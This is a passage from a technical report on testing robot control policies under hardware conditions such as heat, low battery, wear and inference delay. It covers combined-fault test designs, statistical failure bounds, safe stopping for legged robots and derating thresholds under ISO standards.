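Here s is the average image age, s₀ is the age without a delay, and I is the number of steps the robot pauses per chunk. A λ of 2 means that the task is as hard as it would be without a delay and with a target moving twice as fast. The researchers fitted a and b for each task. With their values for π0.5, a 200 ms delay has these effects:

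| Task | a (image age) | b (pauses) | λ if the robot waits | λ if it keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Set a bowl on a plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Pick up a bowl | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Open a drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.94 |

Keeping the robot moving almost removes the effect of the delay for the drawer and the basket. It helps much less with the two bowl tasks, which need fresher images. The formula's predicted success rates were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at delays left out of the fit. The formula works less well for GR00T N1.7, which completed the basket task in only 52% of episodes even with an almost stationary basket and no delay.

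Pausing while a slow computer works out the next actions can be the better choice for a robot that handles still objects. With a 250 ms delay and an almost stationary basket, π0.5 succeeded in 91% of episodes when it waited and 76% when it kept moving. The delay lasted half of each ten-action chunk, so after the first chunk, the moving robot executed only the last five actions of each.

A small test on a real SO-101 arm gave similar results. The arm never failed with still targets at delays of up to 467 ms. With a small bag moving at 2 cm per second, it succeeded in three of five attempts at a delay of 267 ms and in none at 467 ms.

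### Why the delay changes on the same robot

The delays in these tests were mostly fixed, but on a working robot they depend on the hardware's condition. A processor lowers its clock speed (throttles) when it reaches its temperature limit or a cap on its power. A robot's computer often shares a closed body and a battery with hot motors. Programs for mapping or video recording compete with the policy for the processor, and if the policy runs on a remote server, other traffic can slow the network.

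Under the timing rule, NEO-VLA's 262 ms latency can grow by only 15% before its 30-step chunk becomes too short at 50 Hz, or by only 5% if the conversion to joint angles is included. A processor that slows down at its rated temperature limit is working as designed, so under ISO 21448 a hot processor is a potential triggering condition, not a fault.

None of these teams reports how inference time changes as a robot's computer heats up or its battery runs down. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran one model on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and varied only how many actions the simulated arm executed from each chunk. The model always computed 50-step chunks, but its median inference time ranged from 353 to 457 ms. The team doesn't explain this variation, which could come from the processor lowering its clock speed between requests, from heat, or from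 competition with the simulator.

The evidence on networks and shared computers is a little better. *VLALagBench* assumes network delays of about 5 ms over Wi-Fi 7, 25 ms over 5G and 200 ms to a slow cloud server. Black and colleagues' local network added 10 to 20 ms, and two of the four computers in the UR10e experiment had a network delay of about 161 ms.

Sharing a server among robots can reduce success even if each reply is fast. In one *VLALagBench* comparison, two systems had delays of 38 and 43 ms, which both count as one 50 ms control step. One system could answer 20 requests per second from each robot, and the other only 5. With a plate moving at 7.5 cm per second, the best settings gave 95% success at 20 requests per second and 82% at 5.

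### Average delay, jitter and worst case

The average delay can be acceptable even when some delays are long enough to interrupt the robot. Suppose 19 requests take 200 ms each and the 20th takes 600 ms. The average is 220 ms, which is short enough for a 30-step chunk at 50 Hz, but the robot runs out of actions on the 20th request. Engineers call this variation jitter. If an arm waits for each chunk in a still scene, jitter only makes the pauses uneven. But an arm meant to keep moving stops mid-movement, and a walking robot may fall if it holds its last posture.

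On the Orin Nano, the 95th percentile of inference time was 10 to 38 ms above the median, or up to two control steps at 50 Hz. The median itself shifted by about 100 ms between settings, so jitter measured in one short run can badly underestimate how much the delay will vary over a day. The worst case is longer than the 95th percentile, which one request in 20 exceeds, or about six a minute for a robot that makes two requests per second.

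Xie and colleagues handle varying delay in software by measuring the delay of every request and skipping the corresponding number of actions. Real-time chunking keeps a list of recent delays and plans for the largest, which protects against ordinary jitter but not against the first unusually long delay. Neither method helps once the delay exceeds half the chunk.

Engineers can also make the delay constant. In the SO-101 test, the model had a median inference time of 209 ms, but the researchers held back each chunk of actions until at least 267 ms after the image it was based on, so that nearly every chunk took effect at the same delay. This adds 58 ms to a typical request, but it lets engineers train and test the policy with a single known delay. They would have to choose that delay from measurements taken with a hot processor and a busy network, and a watchdog would still have to stop the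 robot safely when a chunk arrives too late.

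## Testing a policy across hardware states

A policy that tolerates two hardware conditions separately can fail when they occur together. *RoboAda* (2026) tested an ordinary robot-arm policy and three methods that adapt a policy while it runs, using two errors from Lee and colleagues' RoboStress benchmark. One doubles joint friction, and the other removes the torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

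| Policy | No error | Friction | Gravity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 28.3% | 40.8% | 6.7% |
| AdaJEPA | 95.0% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 5.8% |
| ALRA | 95.0% | 52.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% |
| TTT layer | 46.7% | 35.8% | 43.3% | 21.7% |

If the two errors acted independently, the ordinary policy would succeed about 12% of the time with both (97.5% × 0.29 × 0.42). It actually succeeded 6.7% of the time, and the other three also did worse than this calculation predicts. The ranking also changed with the errors present. AdaJEPA beat the ordinary policy with each error alone but not with both, while the TTT layer was by far the worst without errors and the best with both.

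On a working robot, the conditions also cause one another. A heavy load heats the motors and drains the battery. Suppose the motors are hot in 20% of runs and the battery is low in 20%. A simulator that draws the two independently will combine them in 4% of runs. If both result from the same long, heavily loaded shifts, they could occur together in close to 20% of runs on the real robot. Another 16% of the simulator's runs would have hot motors and a well-charged battery, a combination that might hardly ever occur on the real robot.

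The policy also affects which combinations of hardware states occur. Under the baseline policy, Ségas and colleagues' Go2 overheated after carrying 5 kg for 19 minutes at 244 watts, using about 77 watt-hours. Under the thermal policy, it drew about 412 watt-hours from a full battery. The motors therefore reached their limit under the baseline policy with roughly four-fifths of the charge left, so a run that started with cold motors and a full battery could never reach a state with hot motors and an empty battery. A team needs logs from the policy it is testing, and new logs after retraining it.

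### Setting ranges and levels

A test range should start from measurements. *Fingers as Legs* (2026), on a robot hand that crawls on its fingertips, measured friction in three loaded pulls and got values from 0.80 to 0.97. It then trained the policy with friction from 0.30 to 1.30, since three pulls can't cover every surface. *ECO* (2026), on humanoid walking, similarly matches its simulated sensor noise and bias to the size of the real robot's errors.

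Test results are harder to interpret when the ranges are invented. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) uses curves that reduce an actuator's capacity based on temperature, voltage and current. The curves make experiments repeatable, but the team didn't fit them to a real actuator, so passing at a given stress level doesn't show that a policy would work at any particular temperature.

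For most conditions, the test range can run from the mildest value in the logs to slightly past the limit in the specification. It should also include values absent from training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends evaluating on such held-out settings, including unfamiliar sensor conditions and delays.

The next step is to choose a few levels within each range. *Workflows for safety engineers*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, suggests dividing a continuous range into classes, such as short and medium visibility. For robot hardware, equally spaced levels are often a poor choice. A delay matters most at around half an action chunk, where the robot starts to run out of actions. In RoboStress, most of the harm from increased friction occurred between 1 and 1.5 times the nominal value, so a level at 1.25 is more useful than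 one at 1.75.

ASAM also recommends a sensitivity analysis to find out which parameters matter. Engineers should be careful about dropping a condition on that basis. A low battery, for example, would look harmless in a test of steady walking.

### Twelve cases instead of 729

Six conditions at three levels each make 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Running each combination once for half an hour would take about 365 hours. A pairwise covering design needs far fewer runs because it requires only that every level of each condition appear with every level of every other condition at least once.

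Each condition has three levels, from 1 (mildest) to 3 (most severe). Any two conditions have nine combinations of levels, so a design that covers them all needs at least nine cases. For six conditions, the following twelve cases are enough.

| Case | Heat | Low battery | Load | Wear | Sensor offset | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
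| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Cases 3 and 10 combine hot motors with an empty battery. Case 12 combines them with a full one, which happens just after a battery change. If a combination can't arise during a normal run, the team can still create it by starting with a partly discharged battery. Deleting the case instead would also remove other pairs that no other case covers.

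The twelve cases cover at most 240 of the 540 ways to combine the levels of three conditions. Case 3 combines all the most severe levels, but the most severe levels don't always cause the most failures. Mehta and colleagues' robot, for example, lost light boxes more often than heavy ones. When a case fails, the result doesn't show which condition was responsible. Repeating the case up to six times, easing a different condition each time, usually narrows down the cause.

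### Choosing between simulation and the robot

Most combinations of hardware states are best tested in simulation, where a team can set any state at once. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a tool that injects gradual actuator loss, growing sensor bias, and a drop in supply voltage.

Several conditions are easy to create on a real robot too. Software can add an offset to a joint reading or delay a command, and a technician can strap on a weight or fit a half-empty battery. Heating the robot takes longer, although having it stand in a deep crouch speeds this up. Wear is the hardest to reproduce because it requires an old gearbox. A sensible approach is to run all twelve cases in simulation, then repeat on hardware those that failed or nearly failed, along with at least one long, hot run.

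A simulator is useful for testing a policy across hardware states only if its robots fall when real ones would. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators trained on recordings of an ANYmal robot in which it never fell. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Before trusting a simulator that shows few or no falls, a team should therefore test it on a case in which the real robot is known to fall.

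*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) warns that a fitting program can find parameters that reproduce a recorded fall in simulation but correspond to no plausible physical change. If the fitted knee friction is twenty times the highest measured value, for example, something else probably caused the real fall.

### Searching for failures

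Testing three levels per condition can miss a failure that lies between them. A search program can look for such failures by running many simulations, concentrating on the region where the outcome is uncertain. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) did this for pick-and-place robot arms, varying eight parameters, including the object's mass, its centre of mass, surface friction and an error of up to 0.04 radian (2.3°) in joint position.

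The first 20,000 runs, split between two arms, covered the ranges evenly. The program then ran one of the arms, a Franka, another 10,000 times in the region where it had succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card. It produced a formula for the friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

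An object of 0.5 kg needs a friction coefficient of 0.56, and one of 1 kg needs 0.82. Above about 1.4 kg, the formula gives a required coefficient of more than 1.2, the highest value tested. A test that varied only mass or only friction would have shown a single limit, but not how that limit changes with the other variable.

The formula is a rough guide because the risk model behind it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one only 78% of the time. The search looks for the doubtful region one parameter at a time and then takes the overlap, so it could miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of parameter values. The controller was also scripted rather than learned.

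Kim also tested seven VLAs, and all of them failed all 68 scenarios, including the ordinary ones. One of the seven had succeeded in 97.65% of episodes in the simulator it was tuned for. These failures don't show how hardware states affect the policies, because the policies don't work in Kim's simulator to begin with.

When real tests are hard to run in large numbers, a search can use a simulator to choose which ones to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts failures from the simulator, corrects the predictions after each batch of real tests, and favours cases unlike those already tried. With the same number of real tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. In one task, the search varied the speed commands given to a Unitree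 Go2. Neither Kim nor Parashar and colleagues searched over motor temperature or battery voltage, though both methods could in principle take them as inputs.

### Running long enough

The Go2 that overheated after 19 minutes would have passed every ten-minute trial that started cold. In the single-motor example from the section on heat, the motor goes through a little over half of its temperature rise in ten minutes and takes 42 minutes to reach 96%.

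Even long tests can be too short. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) evaluates simulated humanoids, some carrying a 15 kg payload, in a continuous 1,000-second run with changing speed commands. The usual episode lasts 20 seconds, but 1,000 seconds is still less than 17 minutes.

How long a fault lasts can matter even without heat. Jo and colleagues locked one joint of a simulated arm for part of a task, then released it and let the policy continue with a healthy arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task. By the time the joint was released, the arm was in positions that the policy couldn't recover from.

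A run should last until the motor temperatures level off, the battery is empty or the longest permitted job is over, whichever comes first. If that takes too long, the team can preheat the motors and run a shorter test, as long as the starting temperature was measured in a full-length run.

The breaks between runs also matter. If the Go2 had started a second ten-minute trial straight after the first, it would have overheated about nine minutes into it. With an hour's rest in between, it might have passed both. A team that doesn't record the starting temperature can't tell whether a result reflects the policy or how long the robot rested beforehand.

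### Counting failures

The team has to define failure before counting it. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, one policy trained on a very wide range of conditions kept the robot from falling by making it walk on its knees instead of upright. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit, so a policy that quits immediately doesn't pass as safe.

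When testing a policy across hardware states, it is better to record task success and safety separately, because a hot robot that puts down its load and stops has failed its task but done what a safety engineer would want.

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs:

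p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A team that accepts 90% confidence needs only about 45 runs without a failure to bound the failure rate at 5%. With one failure in 59 runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence rises to 7.8%, and bringing it back to 5% takes 93 runs in total with no further failures. GS and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives exact bounds for any number of failures.

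The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. With a rest after each run, the overheating Go2 could complete 299 ten-minute trials, which would put the bound on its failure rate at about 1%, and still shut down on every twenty-minute walk. Similarly, if a team divides 60 clean runs equally among the twelve cases above, the overall bound is 5%, but each case has only five runs and a bound of 45%.

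The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. GS and colleagues ensure this in simulation by resetting everything before each episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that trials on real robots can depend on one another when they share a set-up or an operator, or when the robot operates continuously. Ten runs with one robot on one warm afternoon provide less information than ten runs on different days. The simplest remedy is to count a whole shift, from a cold start until the battery runs out, as one run.

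### Rare states that cause most failures

Suppose that 5% of a robot's runs happen with hot motors and that 20% of those fail, while the other runs fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095

or about 1.1%. Hot runs cause 0.01 of that total, so 5% of the runs are responsible for 91% of the failures.

Random testing is a poor way to discover this. Of 59 random runs, about three are hot, and there is a 52% chance that none of the 59 fails. If the team deliberately makes 20 hot runs, the chance of seeing no failure is about 1%.

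The team can then weight each result by how often the state occurs. If 5% of normal runs are hot, and 59 hot runs and 299 other runs are all clean, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.2%. The confidence is at least 90%, a little lower than for a single bound, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) automates the same idea by sampling critical regions more often than they normally occur.

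The weights given to each hardware state can go out of date even if the robot doesn't change. If a hot summer raises the share of hot runs from 5% to 20%, the overall failure rate rises from 1.1% to 4.1%.

### Stopping early

A team that watches its results come in will be tempted to stop when they look good. If it restarts its count after every failure without changing anything, it will eventually get 59 clean runs in a row, after about 390 runs on average if the policy fails 5% of the time.

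Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence from the start. They are most useful for comparing policies, because comparisons take many trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test that compares two policies and can stop as soon as the difference is clear.

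*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extended this to any number of policies. It directs the next trial to the policies that are hardest to tell apart, and it limits the chance of any wrong ranking no matter when the team stops testing. On real-world robot benchmarks, it needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with the same kind of guarantee. It can use simulation results to decide which comparisons to make first. If the simulator is wrong, the team may need more trials, but the guarantee still holds.

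*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) argues that graded scores can also help. For a walking robot, the score could be the smallest torque reserve during a run, which distinguishes a stable walk from a near fall.

The better of two policies may still not be safe enough. To assess a single policy, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines real runs with simulations to bound its average performance. The bound is valid no matter when testing stops, but Chen and Weng have so far demonstrated the method only on synthetic examples.

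### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

In its 2019 text, ISO accepts a system's response to a triggering event if the probability of a hazardous event is below a preset target and no scenario is systematically unacceptable for a specific vehicle. A low average probability across a fleet is therefore not enough if the probability is high in one particular case. ISO's example is a structure that always makes an emergency braking system brake too hard.

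For robots, the second condition matters because hardware ages unevenly. Suppose that 99 robots in a fleet of 100 fail in 0.1% of runs, and one with a worn knee fails in 10%. The fleet's average is about 0.2%, which would meet a target of 0.5%, but people who work beside the worn robot face a hundred times the risk of those who work beside the others. Applying ISO's rule to a single worn machine goes somewhat beyond its example but fits its wording. A team should include its oldest robots in the tests. On each, 29 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence.

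The target is harder to set for robots than for cars. ISO suggests deriving it from accident statistics or similar functions already in use, and takes into account how often people are exposed to the hazard. Where no data exist, a maker can argue that the new system is at least as safe overall as existing ones. Few humanoids have worked near the public for long, so a maker may have little to compare with.

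ISO also classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or unsafe. Tests and searches reveal unknown unsafe scenarios, which engineers can then make safe by improving the system or restricting its use. ASAM describes one argument that few unsafe scenarios remain unknown, which is that the test scenarios cover the whole range of operating conditions densely enough to reveal almost all the unsafe ones.

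That argument works only for conditions that somebody listed. If a team tests every combination of heat, voltage and load but never considers that the robot's computer slows down when it is hot, more tests of the same kind won't help. Long runs of ordinary work on several robots of different ages are slower and less systematic, but they can expose a condition nobody thought to vary.

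## Monitoring the hardware and restricting what the robot may do

Tests show which hardware states a policy can't handle, but the robot also has to stay out of those states while it works. When it detects a hot motor or a low battery, it can warn an operator and carry on, or it can derate, which means lowering its own limits on speed, torque or load. It can also switch to another policy, such as one that walks on straighter legs and heats the knees less. Finally, it can finish its current step and park somewhere safe, or stop at once.

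A warning helps only if someone is there to act on it. Stopping at once is usually the safe choice for an arm on a table, but it is often the most dangerous one for a legged robot. Walking to a place to park may take several minutes, so the robot has to start early.

### Cutting power to a robot that balances

Standard Bots' *Safety* manual describes an emergency stop on a fixed arm in which the controller slows the arm down, cuts power to the motors and engages the brakes. This is a Category 1 stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.

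A legged robot can't stay upright without motor power. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), a safety-related stop on a Spot with an arm is a Category 0 stop. The arm collapses and, on flat ground, the body sinks to the floor. On stairs or a slope, the robot may tip over. The manual says operators should allow at least 1.2 metres of space in front of and behind the robot, and 2 metres to the side. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* says more generally that a humanoid's fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

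Locking the joints isn't a good alternative. Boston Dynamics explains that legs locked in a random posture would probably unbalance the robot and make impacts during a fall more likely and more severe. UBTECH's *Precautions* for a research humanoid describe a button that freezes every joint. If the robot is standing, someone then has to hold it up. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describe a compromise for the RBQ robot dog, whose rear button puts the joints into high damping, so they resist movement while the robot settles to the floor. The robot can still slide or roll down a slope once its motors are off.

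Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers programmers two stop levels, one that cuts Spot's power at once and one that makes it stop and sit first. The company's *Robot Services* guide recommends the second where possible. When a program uses this service, its computers must also check in regularly, and Spot turns its motors off if they don't. A network delay can therefore make the robot fall even if the delay is harmless to the policy.

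Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a similar problem with the company's humanoid, Digit, whose external safety controller made it fall when communication failed. The company then added an onboard safety computer and a Category 1 stop so that Digit can come to a controlled stop before losing power. Its deployed robots still work behind barriers.

A controlled stop needs torque, which an overheated or underpowered robot may no longer have, so the monitor has to act before the hardware's own protection does. The Unitree Go2 handles a low battery fairly well. According to Unitree, it flashes a yellow light and crouches by itself within ten minutes. But the RBQ may cut motor power when its battery is low. UBTECH recommends using a stand for its humanoid during long standby because an automatic shutdown can make the robot fall.

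The Unitree G1's battery cuts its output at 39 V, according to Unitree's *G1 Battery and Charger*. If such a cut-off responded to brief voltage drops as well as to discharge, a jump like the PM-01's, which pulled the voltage down to 34.7 V, would switch the robot off in mid-air.

Where the robot stops matters too, because it may block a staircase, for example, until it can move again. Lasca, in *[Unitree Go1] Thermal shutdown*, reported several shutdowns of a robot dog on outdoor walks. Each time, the robot couldn't stand up again until it had cooled for 15 to 30 minutes. This is one owner's experience.

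### How many minutes are left

Heat builds up slowly enough for a robot to plan its stop. Suppose its hottest motor is at T₀ and would eventually settle at T_s if the robot kept moving in the same way. With a single time constant τ, the time until the motor reaches a limit T_max is

t = τ · ln[(T_s − T₀)/(T_s − T_max)]

If T_s is below T_max, the motor never reaches the limit.

In Ségas and colleagues' simulations, the baseline policy was heading toward a steady-state temperature of 131 °C with a 5 kg load in air at 30 °C. The real test was at 22 °C, which lowers the steady state to about 123 °C. The robot started at room temperature and shut down at about 86 °C after 19 minutes. With these figures, the formula gives a time constant of about 19 minutes.

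Now suppose the hottest motor is at 60 °C. The time left before shutdown is

19 · ln(63/37) ≈ 10 minutes

The robot shouldn't use all of it, because sitting down also produces heat. Five seconds in a deep crouch at 20 newton-metres would warm a thigh motor by about 3 °C, and the thermal model is typically off by a degree or so. A working limit of 80 °C allows for both, and the motor reaches it in 7.3 minutes. If the nearest safe place to sit is three minutes' walk away, the robot has to change what it is doing in about four minutes, when the motor reaches 73 °C.

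At that point, the robot could also put down its load and continue without it. In simulation, the motor in the unloaded baseline was heading for 91 °C in air at 30 °C, or about 83 °C in the cooler room. The motor would then take about 23 minutes to warm from 73 to 80 °C, instead of three.

Slowing down may cool the motors less than expected, because the legs still carry the same weight and there is less airflow. In the team's model, a front thigh or calf motor loses about an eighth less heat to the air per degree of temperature difference at 0.5 metres per second than at 1 metre per second. A governor should therefore check that a lower speed would reduce the predicted steady-state temperature before slowing the robot.

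The accuracy of these times depends on the steady-state estimate, and the baseline's predicted temperature typically varied by 14 °C between trained policies. If the true steady state were 137 °C instead of 123 °C, the ten minutes would shrink to eight. The robot should therefore repeat the calculation every few seconds. The calculation also uses a single time constant, although the body warms more slowly than the motors. A full thermal model can account for that difference.

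### Thresholds that don't flicker

A robot that parks at 80 °C and sets off again at 79 °C with the same load will be back at its limit in 26 seconds. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which uses one threshold for imposing a restriction and a safer one for lifting it. With a restart threshold of 60 °C, the motor needs at least eight minutes to cool in a room at 22 °C, and probably longer because a parked robot gets no airflow from walking.

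Some restrictions shouldn't lift automatically. Lenovo says that on its Daystar robot, ordinary warnings clear once the cause is gone, but motor protection stays on until the robot is rebooted. Restrictions triggered by low voltage should work similarly, because the voltage recovers when the robot rests even though the battery has gained no charge.

The table gives example settings. The heat settings come from the worked example, the battery settings are for a pack that cuts out at 39 V, and the load settings are for a robot dog rated to carry 5 kg near its centre line. A maker would have to set its own values from tests.

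| Condition | Signal | Restrict when | Lift when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor heat | Hottest motor temperature and predicted steady state | 73 °C and heading above 80 °C | Below 60 °C | Put the load down or switch to a cooler gait; otherwise park |
| Battery voltage | Lowest terminal voltage in the last minute | Below 43 V | Only after charging or a battery change | No jumping, running or stairs; park and sit |
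| Carried load | Force sensors, or joint torques while standing still | Over 5 kg or 2 cm off centre | Under 4.5 kg and within 1.5 cm | Refuse the load or put it down |
| Joint wear | Friction in a fixed test at the start of each shift, at the same joint temperature | 25% above baseline in three tests running | After repair and retesting | No precise work; arrange an inspection |
| Sensor offset | Disagreement between two independent sensors at rest | Over 1° for 10 seconds | Under 0.5° after recalibration | Level ground only; park and recalibrate |
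| Command delay | Longest time from image to action in the last minute | Over 40% of an action chunk | Under 30% for one minute | Wait for each chunk if the scene is still; otherwise stop the task |

A missing reading should count as a bad one. If the temperature sensor in a knee stops reporting, the knee may be hot. For a walking robot, stopping the task also means handing balance to an onboard controller, because holding the last posture can make the robot fall.

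### Shrinking the permitted conditions

Thresholds like these can feed into a wider scheme, such as the one Colwell and colleagues proposed in 2018. In their scheme, an automated vehicle keeps a description of its operational design domain in software and updates it as its capabilities degrade. The vehicle then chooses a response that suits its remaining capabilities and its surroundings. For instance, a car with a weak forward sensor might keep driving slowly in good weather instead of stopping on the motorway.

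A robot could do the same with a list of permitted tasks. In good condition, it may carry 5 kg, climb stairs and walk at 1 metre per second. It removes stairs from the list when a knee is warm, and fast walking when the battery is low. Conditions can do more harm together than separately, so combinations also need to be tested and given their own entries.

Fu and colleagues note that limiting an automated vehicle's functions can make it less useful. Restricting the domain at run time reduces this problem compared with a permanent ban, because the robot is barred from climbing stairs only while its knee is warm.

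The hardest case is a robot that loses permission to use stairs while it is already on them. It can't comply immediately, and stopping there may be worse than continuing. At the bottom of the staircase, the robot should therefore predict whether its motors and battery will last until the next landing. If the prediction is wrong, it should continue to the nearest landing and park.

ISO 21448 also has a clause on handing over authority, which in a car usually means giving control to the driver. A remote operator who takes over a robot can choose a safer route but can't increase the torque its knees can produce.

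### When derating causes the fall

The main objection to derating is that it can make the robot respond in ways the policy never encountered in training. If the software caps the torque of a warm knee without passing the limit to the policy, then, as with a low battery, the policy receives no sign of the limit until the robot stumbles and the knee folds because it can't produce enough torque.

A low fixed torque cap may cause a fall that the warm motor would not have caused. One second at 20 newton-metres heats a Go2 thigh motor by roughly 0.6 °C, so a motor at 75 °C can usually supply the torque for a brief recovery. Limiting the average heating protects the motor from a slow build-up of heat and still leaves enough torque to recover from a stumble. Designers can't ignore peaks completely, because the copper heats faster than the measured motor temperature rises, but a low fixed cap is a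 poor choice for a legged robot. Ségas and colleagues observe that engineers have mostly limited torque on fixed or slow-moving robots, where the limit doesn't endanger balance.

A lower speed command is safer for most walking policies, since they take speed as an input and have trained over a range of speeds. A VLA often has no speed input, but an operator can slow the arm by playing each action chunk at half speed, which also gives a slow computer twice as long to deliver the next chunk. However, joint friction is higher at low speed, so slowing a worn arm could make its small corrections worse.

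It makes sense to start with restrictions that don't affect how the policy works, such as a shorter route, a lighter load or more distance from people, and then to restrict the robot through commands that the policy has trained with. If a torque cap is unavoidable, the team should vary the cap during training and give the policy its current value. The drone study on battery voltage suggests that giving the policy this value could help.

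Switching policies is also risky because the second policy may take over mid-stride, in a posture it has never started from. Each derated mode and each switch is in effect another hardware state, so the team has to test it like the others.

### Standards in late 2026

The rules for industrial arms are fairly settled. ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that this edition became a harmonised standard under the EU Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A maker that follows it can therefore presume that its robot meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

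The new edition assigns each safety function a default performance level, which is an ISO 13849 measure of reliability. A protective stop needs level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, while an emergency stop needs the less demanding level c. Designers can deviate from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment. The edition also requires a "normal stop", for example at the end of a shift, which must not release the load unintentionally. This is close to finishing and parking, but ISO wrote the standard for industrial robots in general. In its proposal for a separate standard on balancing robots, ISO notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility.

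That separate standard is ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies to machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, so it should cover falls caused by a protective shutdown. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Part 2, on integrating these robots into applications, will follow separately. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

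Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots in homes and shops. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

Agility Robotics expects the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 to replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. ISO 10218 was listed under the Directive in September, so a maker planning to sell a robot after the change has to check whether the presumption of conformity still applies.

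China is at an earlier stage with humanoids. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 3 December the industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including electrical and mechanical safety standards.

A maker of a balancing robot therefore can't yet rely on a finished standard for that type of machine. The maker can use existing standards for the reliability of the robot's stop functions, but has to justify its own derating thresholds through a risk assessment and tests.

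### Keeping the limits valid

Thresholds that suit a new robot may not suit the same robot a year later. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added clause 13 on the operation phase, which covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems. For a robot, the observations should include every automatic restriction and protective shutdown as well as every fall. A robot that parks safely because of a hot knee is doing what it should, but if this happens every afternoon, its job or policy needs changing.

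The log can be small. Ségas and colleagues recorded motor temperatures, torque and speed statistics, voltage and current every two seconds, which was enough to rebuild their thermal model. An operator should add the load, the longest command delay and the versions of the policy and firmware. According to Boston Dynamics, Spot can save data from before an incident, which helps when nobody was watching.

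The team can also use these logs to track how often each hardware state occurs and update its estimate of the failure rate. Comparing robots that do the same job is useful too. If one robot's left knee runs 10 °C hotter than the same knee on the others, it is worth inspecting long before it reaches any threshold. Agility Robotics also argues for monitoring deployed models for poor performance, drift and conditions that nobody anticipated in development.

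Operators can recalibrate each sensor on its schedule, with an extra check after a fall or a repair. Replacing a part requires more than calibration, because the policy then controls a slightly different robot.

| Replaced | What may change | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Motor or gearbox | Friction, backlash, encoder zero, cooling | Joint calibration, friction baseline, a short motion recording, one full-length hot run |
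| Battery | Internal resistance, weight distribution | Voltage during the hardest permitted movement, a run down to the parking threshold |
| Motor firmware | Gains, torque limits, delay, shutdown temperature | Delay measurement, the combined-condition tests, every stop function |
| Onboard computer | Inference time, especially when hot | Longest delay over a full shift |
| Policy | Gait, heating, power use, response to every condition | The whole test programme |

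The thermal model may still work after a motor replacement, since a model fitted to one Go2 also predicted temperatures on another. One hot run is enough to check. A battery can affect the robot's balance as well as its voltage. Spot's battery accounts for 5.2 kg of the robot's 33.8 kg, according to Boston Dynamics, so a lighter replacement would shift the centre of mass.

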